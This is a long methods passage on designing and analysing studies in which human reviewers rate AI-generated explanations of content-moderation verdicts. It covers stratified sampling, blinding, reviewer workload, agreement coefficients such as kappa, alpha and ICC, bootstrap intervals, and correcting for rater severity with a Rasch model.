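Most of a model's verdicts are correct and concern easy cases, so a random sample, though the simplest to draw, will contain few difficult ones. The models in *Safeguarding Decentralized Social Media* most often rated posts as fully compliant, so the researchers sorted the posts into five ranges of compliance score, called strata, and drew six from each. *Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content* used the rules as strata, with 100 comments for each type of violation and 100 that broke no rule.

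For explanations of moderation verdicts, the most important strata are the rule, the language, the difficulty of the case and whether the verdict is correct. People tend to forget to stratify by correctness. If a model is right 90 percent of the time, a random sample of 200 verdicts contains about 20 wrong ones. With five rules and two languages, that leaves about two for each combination, which is far too few because reviewers most need a good explanation when the verdict is wrong. *GSPR* avoided this problem by taking 80 correct and 80 incorrect verdicts.

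A balanced sample of 200 explanations could combine five rules, two languages, two levels of difficulty, and correct and incorrect verdicts. Each of the 40 combinations would have only five explanations, too few to support conclusions about that combination, but the sample would include 100 incorrect verdicts and 40 explanations for each rule. Small groups are easy to over-interpret. In *Revealing Hidden Mechanisms of Cross-Country Content Moderation with Natural Language Processing*, evaluators rated 15 explanations per model in each of five countries. With 15 scores on a five-point scale, changing one score from 5 to 1 lowers the average by 0.27.

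A balanced sample doesn't match the platform's mix of correct and wrong verdicts, so its overall average means little by itself. Suppose explanations of correct verdicts average 4.2 for usefulness and explanations of wrong ones average 2.4. The balanced sample averages 3.3, but if 90 percent of the platform's verdicts are correct, the weighted average is 0.9 × 4.2 + 0.1 × 2.4, or about 4.0. A study should still report the two averages separately, so that readers can see how useful reviewers find the explanations when the model is wrong.

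The researchers have to establish which verdicts are wrong before the rating starts, preferably using people who will not do the rating. Two policy specialists can judge each post independently, and a third can settle disagreements. If the third finds the case arguable, it should go into a separate stratum, because an explanation of an arguable verdict serves a different purpose from one of a clearly wrong verdict.

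Difficulty also needs a definition independent of the ratings, and a record of past reversals is a good one. To test language models, Alipour and colleagues drew 1,000 cases from each community, half disputed and half undisputed, with approvals and removals balanced in each half. A platform could do the same with decisions that its own reviewers or appeals team overturned. Known weaknesses of models are another source of hard cases. Early versions of the system built by Liartis and colleagues wrongly flagged quotations, especially news headlines, which is the mistake in the case of the man on the bus.

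As well as flagged posts, a sample should include posts that resemble violations but that the model allowed, with its explanations for allowing them, because a model also makes mistakes when it allows something. The prompt has to ask for these explanations, as the one in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) does for posts that need no moderation.

The prompt that produces the explanations is part of the sample too. The prompt in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* requires two or three sentences with verbatim quotations from the policy, and prohibits describing alternatives the model considered. A model that followed this prompt could hardly produce explanation B, which is useful only because it mentions an alternative. If reviewers gave the model's explanations low usefulness scores, the cause could be the prompt rather than the model, and readers can only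 work this out if the study prints the prompt.

### How wrong verdicts lower explanation scores

The study by Liartis and colleagues shows why it matters to separate correct from incorrect verdicts. Eighteen annotators first labelled 1,600 tweets as hate speech or not, with three annotators per tweet. They then rated the system's explanations from 1 to 5 for content (relevance, completeness and correctness) and for fluency. The system ran on either Claude Sonnet 3.7 or smaller open Llama models. Precision in the table is the share of flagged tweets that most annotators also considered hate speech.

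| Language and model | Precision | Content | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, Claude | 0.92 | 4.24 | 4.66 |
| English, Llama-based | 0.82 | 3.92 | 4.59 |
| French, Claude | 0.96 | 4.45 | 4.65 |
| French, Llama-based | 0.92 | 4.40 | 4.66 |
| Greek, Claude | 0.75 | 3.35 | 4.12 |
| Greek, Llama-based | 0.82 | 3.19 | 4.04 |

The Greek explanations have by far the lowest content scores, and Liartis and colleagues consider false positives a likely cause. A quarter of the tweets that Claude flagged in Greek were not hate speech, according to the annotators. The question was how well the explanation reflects why the text constitutes hate speech, so a low score was the only sensible answer for these tweets, however clearly the model had explained itself.

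But false positives cannot be the whole cause. The Llama-based models had the same precision in English and Greek, 0.82, yet the Greek content score was 0.73 points lower. Even if 18 percent of the rated Greek explanations defended a wrong flag and all of those received the lowest score, 1, the rest would average only 3.67, below the English average of 3.92 for correct and incorrect flags together. Fluency was also lower in Greek, which suggests that the models write worse in Greek. The Greek annotators may also have been stricter, if different people rated each language.

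Separate averages for correct and incorrect flags would have done much to settle this. They would not have solved another problem: the same 18 people decided which tweets were hate speech and rated the explanations. An annotator with an unusually narrow idea of hate speech would lower the system's precision and also give its explanations low scores, so the two results are not independent evidence.

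### Running the session

The session begins with practice items that will not appear in the study. Ten are usually enough if they include mixed cases like A and B. Reviewers score them alone, then compare scores and discuss the differences, and the researchers correct any description on the scale that reviewers interpreted differently. After that, the scale should not change. Liartis and colleagues held an introductory workshop with worked examples, recorded it, and kept a channel open for questions throughout. De Grazia and colleagues had a facilitator lead repeated discussions of how to use their labels. Such discussions are useful during practice but harmful once scoring begins, because the reviewers' agreement would then partly reflect what they had told one another.

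**The reviewer's own verdict.** For each case, the reviewer sees the post and the policy and enters her own verdict before she sees the model's verdict and explanation. Otherwise a fluent text like A may persuade her before she has thought of the exception. *Evaluating GPT-3 Generated Explanations for Hateful Content Moderation* reports that persuasive explanations could lead people to misjudge whether a text was hateful. Her own verdict also lets the analyst check whether she gives low scores mainly to explanations of verdicts she disagrees with.

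This order has drawbacks. A reviewer who has already given a verdict may defend it, and in daily work she would probably see the explanation together with the post. The scores therefore describe how useful an explanation seems to someone who has already decided. In *ExPO-HM*, by contrast, annotators could see an expert's reference annotation while they rated the model's rationale. Seeing the reference protects them from being fooled, but it may also lead them to reward rationales that resemble it, and they could mark down an explanation for making a valid point that the reference lacks.

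The reviewer should also see the same context the model had. If the model judged a single comment and she can read the whole conversation, she may mark an explanation as wrong even though it was reasonable given the comment alone. If the study is meant to test how the explanations would work in her real queue, she should instead have everything she normally has, and the report should note that her context differed from the model's.

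Reviewers should not know which model wrote an explanation, or whether a person did. De Grazia and colleagues ran such a blind comparison using 100 videos, including all 51 that involved irony or humour. Three experts each wrote justifications of 35 to 50 words for the labels of 35 videos. They then rated explanations by people and by Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 1 to 5 for relevance, informativeness and groundedness (whether the video supports the claims). No expert rated explanations for a video she had written about.

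Three experts each rated three qualities, giving nine comparisons between human and model explanations. Only one difference was statistically significant. One expert gave the human explanations 4.66 for relevance and the model's 4.37 (p = 0.03). The other two experts gave the model slightly higher scores for relevance. De Grazia and colleagues conclude that models can write explanations comparable in quality to those of human annotators.

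That is a reasonable reading of the averages, but the evidence is weak. If there were no real differences, nine independent tests would produce at least one result below 0.05 about 37 percent of the time, so the single significant result may be chance. The other eight results do not prove that the human and model explanations are equally good. One expert gave the human explanations 3.94 for informativeness and the model's 3.40, yet the difference was not significant (p = 0.06). The averages suggest that each expert rated about 35 pairs, which is too few to detect modest differences. If so, most videos also had only one rater, and we cannot tell how far the experts would have agreed about the same explanation.

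The experts also received the correct labels for each video, so they were judging how well a text justified a known answer. That is easier than deciding whether to trust a model's verdict. Writing style can also reveal a text's source after the author's name is removed. In one pair printed in the paper, only the human text contains spelling mistakes. One safeguard is to ask reviewers at the end to guess the source of each text. If they guess right much more than half the time, the comparison was not really blind.

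Each reviewer should get the cases in a different random order, so that tiredness and practice do not always affect the same explanations. If two models explain the same post, their explanations should be far apart in the queue, unless the study is meant to compare them directly. *ExPO-HM* randomised which model's output came first but showed both on the same screen, where a poor explanation can make the other one look better.

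**Independent scoring.** Reviewers score alone and cannot see one another's scores. If they discuss disagreements afterwards, the original scores should stay in the data, with any revised scores in a separate column.

**Repeated items.** Reviewers should see about a tenth of the cases again, ideally after a week or more, with nothing to mark them as repeats. If a reviewer gives the same explanation a 2 and then a 4, her ratings contain noise that comparing them with her colleagues' ratings would not reveal. Memorable posts make poor repeats because she may remember her score instead of judging again.

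**Limits on exposure.** The material can be distressing, and reviewers have to read it more closely in a rating study than in a normal queue. Liartis and colleagues warned participants about the content and told them they could withdraw at any time without consequences. For employed reviewers, withdrawing must also have no consequences at work, so a manager should not learn who withdrew. Short sessions, blurred images and the option to skip a case also help. Researchers need to record skipped cases, because the remaining scores no longer cover the worst content.

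Removing disturbing posts in advance also limits what the results can establish. *Safeguarding Decentralized Social Media* replaced the most sensitive posts in the lowest compliance ranges with others. This was a sensible way to protect the evaluators, but we cannot judge from their ratings how good the explanations are for extreme content. A platform whose reviewers already handle such material could include a few of these cases, with consent and support.

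### How many hours it takes

If three reviewers each rate 200 explanations and each rating takes three minutes, the total is 200 × 3 × 3 = 1,800 minutes, or 30 hours. Each reviewer works for ten hours, which could be split into five two-hour sessions of 40 explanations.

Repeating 20 explanations adds an hour per reviewer, and two hours of practice each add six hours in total, for a realistic total of 39 hours. Three minutes per rating is enough for a short post and a familiar policy, but tight for a video or for a reviewer who has to look up the rule before entering her own verdict. At five minutes per rating, the same study with repeats and practice takes 61 hours.

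Either way, this is one or two weeks of one full-time employee's work, a small expense for a platform that shows such explanations to its reviewers every day. The cost of reviewers' time is therefore unlikely to be the main reason so few such studies exist. Outside researchers rarely have access to employed reviewers or the posts they judge, and the companies that have both are not obliged to publish their findings.

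## Measuring how far reviewers agree

A study in which three reviewers each rate 200 explanations has 600 scores for usefulness and 600 for clarity. Testing the reliability of these scores directly would take a second panel, which few studies can afford, so researchers estimate it from how far the first panel's members agree. Several coefficients measure this agreement, and their values can differ widely on the same data.

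### The main coefficients

Suppose two reviewers score four explanations for usefulness. One gives them 5, 4, 3 and 2, and the other gives them 4, 3, 2 and 1. The reviewers rank the explanations identically but never give the same score to the same explanation.

Percentage agreement is the share of items that both reviewers rate the same, which here is 0. It is easy to understand, but it treats a gap of one point like a gap of four. It also includes agreement that would happen by chance.

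Cohen's kappa corrects for luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the agreement we would expect if each reviewer gave the same scores but in random order. In the example, each reviewer gives four different scores once each, and both reviewers use 2, 3 and 4. Chance agreement is therefore 3 × ¼ × ¼, or about 0.19, and kappa is (0 − 0.19) / (1 − 0.19), or about −0.23. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance, and a negative value means less than chance.

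Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses:

weighted κ = 1 − (average observed penalty / average penalty expected by chance)

The penalty is either the distance between the two scores (linear weights) or its square (quadratic weights). With quadratic weights, every observed penalty in the example is 1. Pairing the two lists at random would give an average penalty of 3.5, so weighted kappa is 1 − 1/3.5, or 0.71.

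Krippendorff's alpha has the same form, 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement), but calculates the disagreement expected by chance from all reviewers' pooled scores. It works with any number of reviewers and with missing scores, so reviewers can skip a case or answer "cannot judge".

The intraclass correlation (ICC) divides the variation in scores into parts. One part comes from real differences between explanations, another from differences in reviewers' severity, and the rest is left over. There are two main versions:

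ICC for absolute agreement = explanations / (explanations + severity + remainder)

ICC for consistency = explanations / (explanations + remainder)

In the example, the variance is 1.67 for explanations and 0.50 for severity. The remaining variance is 0 because the gap between reviewers is always one point. The ICC is 0.77 for absolute agreement and 1.00 for consistency.

| Measure | Suits | Result for the four explanations |
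|---|---|---|
| Percentage agreement | any categories, as a supplement to the others | 0% |
| Cohen's kappa | two reviewers, unordered categories such as types of error | −0.23 |
| Weighted kappa (quadratic) | two reviewers, an ordered scale | 0.71 |
| Krippendorff's alpha (squared distances) | two or more reviewers, most kinds of scale, missing scores | 0.71 |
| ICC, absolute agreement | two or more reviewers, numerical scores whose level matters | 0.77 |
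| ICC, consistency | the same, when only the ranking matters | 1.00 |

A platform that shows its reviewers only explanations scoring 4 or more needs to measure absolute agreement, because the stricter reviewer would pass one of the four explanations and the other would pass two. Someone who only wants to know which explanations are better can measure consistency instead.

Published studies do not always make clear which version of the ICC they used. For example, *Beyond Relevance-Centric Retrieval* (2026), a paper on choosing documents for search systems, describes its ICC of 0.84 as measuring "absolute consistency", but the printed formula has no term for annotator severity. Three annotators with very different standards could therefore have produced that figure.

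### When 90 percent agreement gives a kappa below zero

Two reviewers mark 100 explanations as clear or unclear:

| | Second reviewer: clear | Second reviewer: unclear |
|---|---|---|
| First reviewer: clear | 90 | 5 |
| First reviewer: unclear | 5 | 0 |

They agree on 90 of the 100. Each says "clear" 95 times, so by chance both would say "clear" on 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25 percent of explanations and "unclear" on 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25 percent. Chance agreement is 90.5 percent, slightly more than they achieved:

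κ = (0.900 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) = −0.005 / 0.095 ≈ −0.05

When nearly all the answers are the same, two people agree most of the time whether or not they read the text. Only agreement on the rare answers can show that they see the same differences, and these reviewers never called the same explanation unclear. Kappa is also unstable here because its denominator, one minus chance agreement, is small. With the same ten disagreements, percentage agreement would stay at 90%, but kappa would be 0.44 if the reviewers had agreed on five unclear explanations and 85 clear ones, and 0.80 if they had agreed on 45 of each.

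Weighting kappa does not solve the problem. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a study of legal texts, reports ratings that were identical 78.6 percent of the time and never differed by more than one point, yet linearly and quadratically weighted kappa were both −0.11.

The ICC has the same weakness, because there is little variation between items to measure when almost every item gets the same score. In *A bilingual AI audiologist built through rubric-guided closed-loop engineering outperforms human audiologists* (Li, Mo and colleagues, 2026), four audiologists rated simulated consultations, half by an AI system and half by human audiologists. One yes-or-no question was whether the follow-up advice was appropriate. Pairs of raters agreed on 83 to 100 percent of consultations, but the ICC was 0.33. On average, 99 percent of the answers were "yes" for the AI's consultations and 80 percent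 for the human ones, so there were few failures with which to test whether the raters could recognise them.

*Structured Security Explanations for Learning-Based Vulnerability Detection* (Trad, Chen and colleagues, 2026), an audit of explanations in computer security, is closer to content moderation. Two people checked 420 explanations of program code, half written by GPT-5.4 and half by a smaller model. They agreed on whether an explanation was correct 83.1 percent of the time (kappa 0.50) and on whether it was complete 84.8 percent of the time (kappa 0.64). These figures imply chance agreement of about 66 percent for correctness and 58 percent for completeness, which accounts for most of the difference between the two kappas. Trad and colleagues also attribute the moderate kappas to the large share of "correct" ratings.

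The overall agreement of 83.1 percent combines very different results for the two models. One rater called 205 of the 210 GPT-5.4 explanations fully correct and the other called 209 fully correct, and they rated the rest partly correct. They therefore agreed on either 204 or 206, depending on whether the one explanation the second rater marked partly correct was among the first rater's five. Kappa for these explanations would be −0.01 with 204 agreements and 0.33 with 206, so it depends heavily on that one rating. For the smaller model, the raters agreed on only 68 or 69 percent. All these figures somewhat overstate how far the raters agreed independently, because they had reconsidered their disagreements with the codebook before anyone calculated agreement.

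Researchers disagree about what to do when kappa is low and raw agreement is high. Some turn to Gwet's AC1, which replaces the estimate of chance agreement with one that stays low when one answer dominates. In the example of 100 explanations, AC1 puts chance agreement at 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 9.5 percent, giving a coefficient of 0.89. *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026) reports two items on which raters agreed for 13 and 14 of 14 models and kappa was 0.00, and concludes that AC1 "correctly reflects the high agreement". (With 14 identical pairs in a single category, kappa is actually 0 divided by 0, so the printed zero is probably a software convention.)

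In *Divergent Recommendations, Convergent Diagnoses* (2026), two sets of labels agreed 95.1 percent of the time, but 93.0 percent agreement was expected by chance. The paper calls the kappa of 0.29, which corrects for chance, "more honest" than the raw figure.

The two positions concern different questions. AC1 is high because reviewers usually give the same answer, and kappa is low because they do not pick out the same exceptions. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) points out that any estimate of chance agreement assumes a model of how people answer, and cites Vach and Gerke's argument that AC1 is therefore a different measure from kappa, not a corrected version of it. An AC1 of 0.89 may be enough for someone checking whether a model's explanations are generally clear, but the kappa of −0.05 should worry anyone who needs to find the unclear ones.

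It helps to report agreement separately for each answer. Of the 190 times either reviewer in the example said "clear", the other agreed 180 times, or 95 percent. Of the ten times either said "unclear", the other never agreed. These two results are more informative than any single coefficient, and readers can calculate whichever coefficient they prefer from the table of counts. A study can also avoid much of the problem by including enough poor explanations, which the balanced sample of correct and wrong verdicts in the previous section should provide.

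### Averaging several reviewers

Most studies average the scores of several reviewers. The average is more reliable than one reviewer's score because individual errors partly cancel out. The Spearman-Brown formula predicts the reliability of an average of k reviewers from the ICC of a single reviewer, r:

reliability of the average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) reports an intraclass correlation (ICC) of 0.269 for a single psychiatrist rating chatbot replies. Differences between replies therefore account for 26.9 percent of the variation in scores, and the raters and error account for the other 73.1 percent. Averaging three raters' scores leaves the variation between replies unchanged and divides the rest by three, to 24.4 percent of the original total. The reliability of the average is therefore 0.269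 / (0.269 + 0.731/3), or 0.525.

Solving the formula for k gives the number of reviewers needed for a target reliability R:

k = R × (1 − r) / (r × (1 − R))

For a target of 0.80, k is 0.80 × 0.731 / (0.269 × 0.20), or 10.9, so the study would need eleven raters. The audiology ratings had a higher single-rater ICC, 0.57 for the overall score.

| Number of raters | Single-rater ICC of 0.269 | Single-rater ICC of 0.57 |
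|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.57 |
| 2 | 0.42 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 0.53 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.65 | 0.87 |
| 11 | 0.80 | 0.94 |

At three minutes per rating, eleven reviewers would need 110 hours to score 200 explanations, compared with 30 hours for three reviewers. Improving the scale or the practice session often takes less time than adding reviewers. Raising the single-reviewer ICC from 0.269 to 0.57 would reduce the number of reviewers needed from eleven to three.

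A study should report reliability both for a single reviewer and for the average across reviewers. The single-reviewer figure applies to a platform that plans to have one reviewer score each explanation, and it is always the lower of the two when reliability is positive. The figure for the average applies to the study's own averaged scores. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to agreement measures for language research, lists the standard labels. ICC(2,1) measures absolute agreement for one rater drawn from a larger pool, and ICC(2,k) measures the same for the average of k raters. Labels beginning with 3 measure consistency and treat the raters as the only ones of interest. Labels beginning with 1 are for studies in which each item has a different set of raters.

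The Spearman-Brown formula assumes that reviewers' errors are independent, which is false if the same training led all the reviewers to overlook an exception and so overrate texts like explanation A. Their scores for these texts rise together, just as they would if the texts were better, so the shared mistake increases the ICC as a real difference in quality would. Adding reviewers from the same training course then makes the average more stable without making it more accurate.

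Working conditions can also cause shared errors. *Reclaimed Slurs Removal Shows Errors in Instagram Carousel Moderation*, published by the Oversight Board, which rules on disputed moderation decisions at Meta, concerns a post containing several images. Reviewers had to decide about an image without access to the full post. Eleven reviewers with the same restricted view would probably have made the same mistake as a single reviewer.

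### Thresholds

Researchers usually compare their coefficient with a published threshold. Landis and Koch proposed the most common labels for kappa in 1977. Krippendorff suggested cut-offs for alpha, and Cicchetti, and later Koo and Li, published competing cut-offs for the ICC.

| Coefficient | Proposed by | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| Kappa | Landis and Koch | up to 0.20 slight, 0.21–0.40 fair, 0.41–0.60 moderate, 0.61–0.80 substantial, above 0.80 almost perfect |
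| Alpha | Krippendorff | below 0.667 unreliable, 0.667–0.800 enough for tentative conclusions, above 0.800 reliable |
| ICC | Cicchetti | below 0.40 poor, 0.40–0.59 fair, 0.60–0.74 good, 0.75 and above excellent |
| ICC | Koo and Li | below 0.50 poor, 0.50–0.75 moderate, 0.75–0.90 good, above 0.90 excellent |

The labels for levels of agreement are easy to mix up. An ICC of 0.84 is "excellent" according to Cicchetti and "good" according to Koo and Li. *Beyond Relevance-Centric Retrieval* calls it "almost perfect", which is a label for kappa.

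Landis and Koch themselves described their divisions as arbitrary. The same two reviewers can get a kappa of −0.05 or 0.80 depending on how many unclear explanations the sample contains, so the sample partly determines whether they meet a fixed threshold. James cites Wong and colleagues, who consider fixed thresholds too rigid for subjective tasks and propose comparing a study's agreement with the agreement found when someone repeats it.

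A bad question can also meet a threshold for agreement. In the study by Sekwenz and colleagues, the only item with an alpha above 0.800 was the one that asked coders three questions at once.

Agreement coefficients are also estimates, and James recommends reporting an interval with each one. In the security audit, the kappa for correctness was 0.50. A simple approximation gives a 95 percent interval from about 0.40 to 0.61, which runs from the top of "fair" to the bottom of "substantial". This interval is too narrow, because the approximation assumes the 420 explanations are independent when they describe only 30 pieces of code.

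Researchers who choose a threshold in advance cannot later declare whatever they found to be acceptable, and a threshold that suits their own decision also gives them this advantage. One way to set it is to convert the ICC into points on the scale. If scores have a standard deviation of 1 point and the single-reviewer ICC is 0.57, the typical error of one reviewer's score is √(1 − 0.57), or 0.66 points. The 95 percent margin is roughly twice that, about 1.3 points either way, so a single score of 3 could easily belong to an explanation that deserves a 2 or a 4. Averaging three reviewers reduces the margin to about 0.7 points, which would be acceptable for finding the worst explanations in a set but too imprecise for deciding whether a particular one deserves a 3 or a 4.

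### An interval around the average score

Reliability concerns the scores of individual explanations. A study's main result is usually an average, such as "reviewers rated usefulness at 3.6", which needs its own uncertainty interval. Repeating the study would involve different explanations and different reviewers, so the interval should account for variation in both.

The bootstrap is a convenient way to calculate it. We treat the scores we have as a stand-in for all the scores we might have collected, draw new samples from them, and see how much the average moves. The version that Owen (2007), in *The pigeonhole bootstrap*, analyses works as follows for 200 explanations and three reviewers:

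1. Put the scores in a grid with one row for each explanation and one column for each reviewer.
2. Draw 200 rows at random, putting each one back before the next draw, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
3. Draw three columns in the same way.
4. Average the scores where the chosen rows and columns meet.
5. Repeat this several thousand times, and use the range that contains the middle 95 percent of the averages.

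A common mistake is to draw from the 600 scores as if they were unrelated. This ignores the fact that one strict reviewer lowers 200 of them at once. Suppose the standard deviation is 0.8 points between explanations, 0.4 between reviewers' average levels and 0.7 for the remainder. The standard error of the overall average is then:

√(0.8²/200 + 0.4²/3 + 0.7²/600) ≈ 0.24

Drawing single scores would give a standard error of about 0.05 and an interval roughly five times too narrow. Nearly all of the true uncertainty comes from the middle term, the reviewers. Doubling the number of explanations to 400 hardly changes the standard error, while doubling the number of reviewers to six reduces it to 0.17.

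Owen notes that McCullagh proved no bootstrap is exact for data of this kind, and finds that drawing rows and columns separately gives slightly too wide intervals when there are many of both. We have only three columns, one for each reviewer, so that finding does not cover our case. There are 27 equally likely ways to draw three reviewers from three with replacement, and one of them draws the strictest reviewer all three times. That is 3.7 percent of draws, more than the 2.5 percent we cut off at the bottom, so the interval begins near the strictest reviewer's own average. For the same reason, it ends near the most lenient reviewer's. If the three averages are 3.2, 3.6 and 4.0, the interval runs from roughly 3.2 to 4.0, a range we could have found from the averages without a bootstrap.

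Even that range is too narrow for a claim about reviewers in general. The textbook interval for an average of three values, which allows for the difficulty of estimating spread from so few, runs from 2.6 to 4.6, half of a five-point scale. With six reviewers who differed by the same amount, it would run from 3.2 to 4.0.

A study with three reviewers can still estimate how those three people would score other explanations of the same kind. If it resamples only the explanations, its confidence interval supports only that narrower claim, and the report should say so. Comparisons between models are also safer than averages, because a strict reviewer who scores both models lowers both averages without changing the difference much. This works only if reviewers roughly agree on how much better one model is.

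The audiology study shows how much can depend on that condition. The AI system scored 1.35 points higher than the human audiologists on a five-point scale, with an interval from 1.16 to 1.53 when Li and colleagues resampled the 58 cases. The AI's lead was 0.64, 1.19, 1.38 and 2.34 points for the four individual raters. If we treat these four figures as a sample of what other audiologists would find, the interval runs from about 0.3 to 2.5. This calculation is rough because the raters did not all score the same cases, but it keeps the AI's lead above zero and makes its size very uncertain. Li and colleagues made a similar check by leaving out each rater in turn, and the lead ranged from 1.10 to 1.60.

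### When reviewers agree and are wrong

In 2023, Meta removed three posts about abortion that used phrases such as "we'll kill you" to mock the other side's position. Human reviewers assessed the posts seven times in total and found a death threat six times. According to the Oversight Board, none of the posts could reasonably be read as a threat and none of the cases was ambiguous. After the Board selected the cases, Meta concluded that its decisions had been wrong.

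The Board considered several possible reasons. The reviewers were not from the region where the users had posted, so they may have missed the political context. Meta also gave them no specific guidance on abortion-related content under its policy on violence. Either problem would affect a whole team. Because the Board selects the cases it hears, this example can't be used to estimate how often reviewers are wrong together, but it shows that near-unanimous reviewers can misread a plain case.

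Those reviewers were judging posts, but the same misreading would also affect how they rated explanations. If a model had written "The user threatens to kill people who have abortions", six of the seven would probably have found it accurate and useful. Their scores would have been close together, which would have raised every coefficient that increases with the closeness of scores and made the study look better.

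James makes the general point that oversimplified or biased guidelines can produce high agreement, and that low agreement can reflect real ambiguity. Reviewers would agree almost perfectly on a scale that scored usefulness by counting sentences, but they might agree much less when applying a well-written scale to disputed posts, because experienced reviewers interpret the user's intent differently.

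To check whether reviewers are right, researchers need an answer that does not come from the reviewers. For the verdicts, researchers already have one if policy specialists decided which verdicts were wrong before the rating began. For the explanations, researchers can add a few with a known fault, such as citing a clause that the policy does not contain. If all three reviewers give such an explanation a 4 for usefulness, they agree perfectly but have all missed the fault.

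## Finding bias in the scores

Even one reviewer's bias can distort a comparison between models. Four biases matter most when people rate explanations: severity, the halo effect, a preference for explanations that support the rater's own verdict, and a preference for fluent, long or confident text. The first two appear in the psychiatrists' ratings mentioned in the previous section, which Jafari and colleagues published in unusual detail.

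### Three psychiatrists and 360 responses

The researchers wrote messages from invented users with mental health problems and collected 360 replies, 90 each from GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2. Three certified psychiatrists spent 90 minutes discussing the scales and practising. Each then scored every reply alone on eight factors, from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), without knowing which model had written it. The replies were responses to users, not explanations of verdicts, so the results apply to moderation only by analogy.

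| Factor | Rater A | Rater B | Rater C | ICC, one rater | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 | 0.087 | −0.203 |
| Likelihood of harm | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 | 0.161 | −0.014 |
| Severity of harm | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 | 0.186 | −0.001 |
| Correctness | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 | 0.204 | 0.067 |
| Empathy and validation | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 | 0.204 | −0.024 |
| Relevance | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 | 0.256 | 0.062 |
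| Actionability and encouragement | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 | 0.274 | 0.131 |
| Active listening | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 | 0.295 | 0.209 |

Every ICC is poor by the usual labels. The psychiatrists disagreed most about replies that risked reinforcing hallucinations, supporting suicidal thoughts or supporting self-harm, where scores were on average 0.60, 0.60 and 0.57 points from the raters' mean. They disagreed least about replies to users with ADHD (0.46). The difference between the suicide and ADHD figures, 0.14 points on a five-point scale, is statistically significant but small.

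### Severity

Comparing reviewers' average scores on the same explanations is the simplest way to show which reviewers score more harshly. For example, Rater A's scores averaged 4.19 and Rater C's 3.64. Both scored every reply, so the gap must come from the raters.

The gap did not bias comparisons between the four models, because each rater scored all of them. But if a platform had Rater A score all the explanations from one system and Rater C score all those from another, the first system would look 0.55 points better even if the two were equally good. If each rater instead scored nine-tenths of one system's explanations and one-tenth of the other's, the false lead would still be 0.44 points.

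Correlations cannot reveal this problem, because subtracting a point from all of one reviewer's scores does not change her correlation with everyone else. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 language models grade student essays. Their correlations with human scores were all between 0.47 and 0.56, yet the harshest and most lenient models differed by 219 points on a 1,000-point scale.

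The best protection is to have every reviewer score the same share of each system's explanations. If that is too expensive, all reviewers should at least score a common set, so that the analyst can estimate the differences between reviewers and correct for them. Training may also help. In one of Sunkavalli's essay collections, two trained human raters differed by about 1 percent of the score range, whereas Raters A and C differed by 14 percent.

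### Opposed standards or a constant gap

Alpha for boundaries was −0.203, worse than chance. Jafari and colleagues take this as a sign of opposed standards, and write that when one rater scored high, others systematically scored low. But a constant gap in severity can also push alpha below zero. Suppose one reviewer gives four explanations 4, 4, 4 and 5, and another gives them 2, 2, 2 and 3. They agree about which explanation is best, yet alpha is −0.47. The ICC for absolute agreement for the same scores is 0.11, which is low but positive.

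The boundaries scores show the same pattern, with a negative alpha and a positive ICC. If the raters had tended to favour opposite replies, the ICC would have been negative too. On all four factors with a negative alpha, the ICC's entire confidence interval is above zero. A rough calculation from the published means and score distributions suggests that the ICC for boundaries would rise from 0.087 to between 0.2 and 0.3 if we ignored differences in severity. That is still poor, so severity is only part of the problem.

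Rater C gave 2 for boundaries to 332 of the 360 replies, or 92 percent. Among the replies Rater A gave a 4, the share was 96 percent, so Rater C's scores varied little with Rater A's.

The interviews that followed the scoring are better evidence of differing standards. Rater C gave a high score for boundaries only if the reply reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. Rater A was satisfied if the reply did not claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Rater C's scores fit a yes-or-no rule, since the 28 replies that did not get a 2 averaged about 3.6. Anyone with the data could test this by checking whether those 28 replies contain the reminder.

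The scale probably contributed to the raters' disagreement. Its description of a 2 begins with "No disclaimer", while a 4 requires a clear statement of the AI's role and a recommendation of professional care where warranted. A reply that recommends care but never mentions being an AI matches neither description. Rater C seems to have based the score on the statement, and Rater A on the recommendation. If each element had its own question, they might have agreed about what each reply contained and differed only on whether the reminder is necessary.

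A rater's severity can also vary by factor. Rater C was the strictest on boundaries and empathy but gave the highest scores on both harm factors. Jafari and colleagues conclude that Rater C saw the most potential for harm, but a 5 on their printed scale means no harm, so Rater C saw the least if the raters used that scale.

Three raters are also a very small sample. Jafari and colleagues describe three clinical outlooks, which put safety, engagement with the user or cultural context first, but only one rater represents each. We therefore cannot tell how many other psychiatrists would score as Rater C did. We also cannot tell how consistent the raters were with themselves, because each scored every reply only once.

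### Separating quality from severity with a Rasch model

When reviewers score different explanations, a raw average mixes the quality of the explanations with the severity of the reviewers. A many-facet Rasch model, which comes from educational testing, estimates the two separately. For each pair of neighbouring scores, it assumes that

log(probability of the higher score / probability of the lower score) = quality − severity − difficulty − threshold

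Each explanation has its own level of quality, and each reviewer has their own level of severity. Each question has its own difficulty, since high scores may be harder to get for usefulness than for clarity. Each step on the scale, such as the step from 3 to 4, has its own threshold.

Suppose an explanation has a quality of 1, and the difficulty and the threshold from 3 to 4 are both 0. For a lenient reviewer with a severity of −0.5, the right-hand side is 1.5. The odds of a 4 over a 3 are then e^1.5, or about 4.5 to 1, so when she gives one of these two scores, it is a 4 about 82 percent of the time. For a strict reviewer with a severity of 1, the right-hand side is 0 and that chance is 50 percent. The software estimates the qualities, difficulties, severities and thresholds that make the observed scores most likely.

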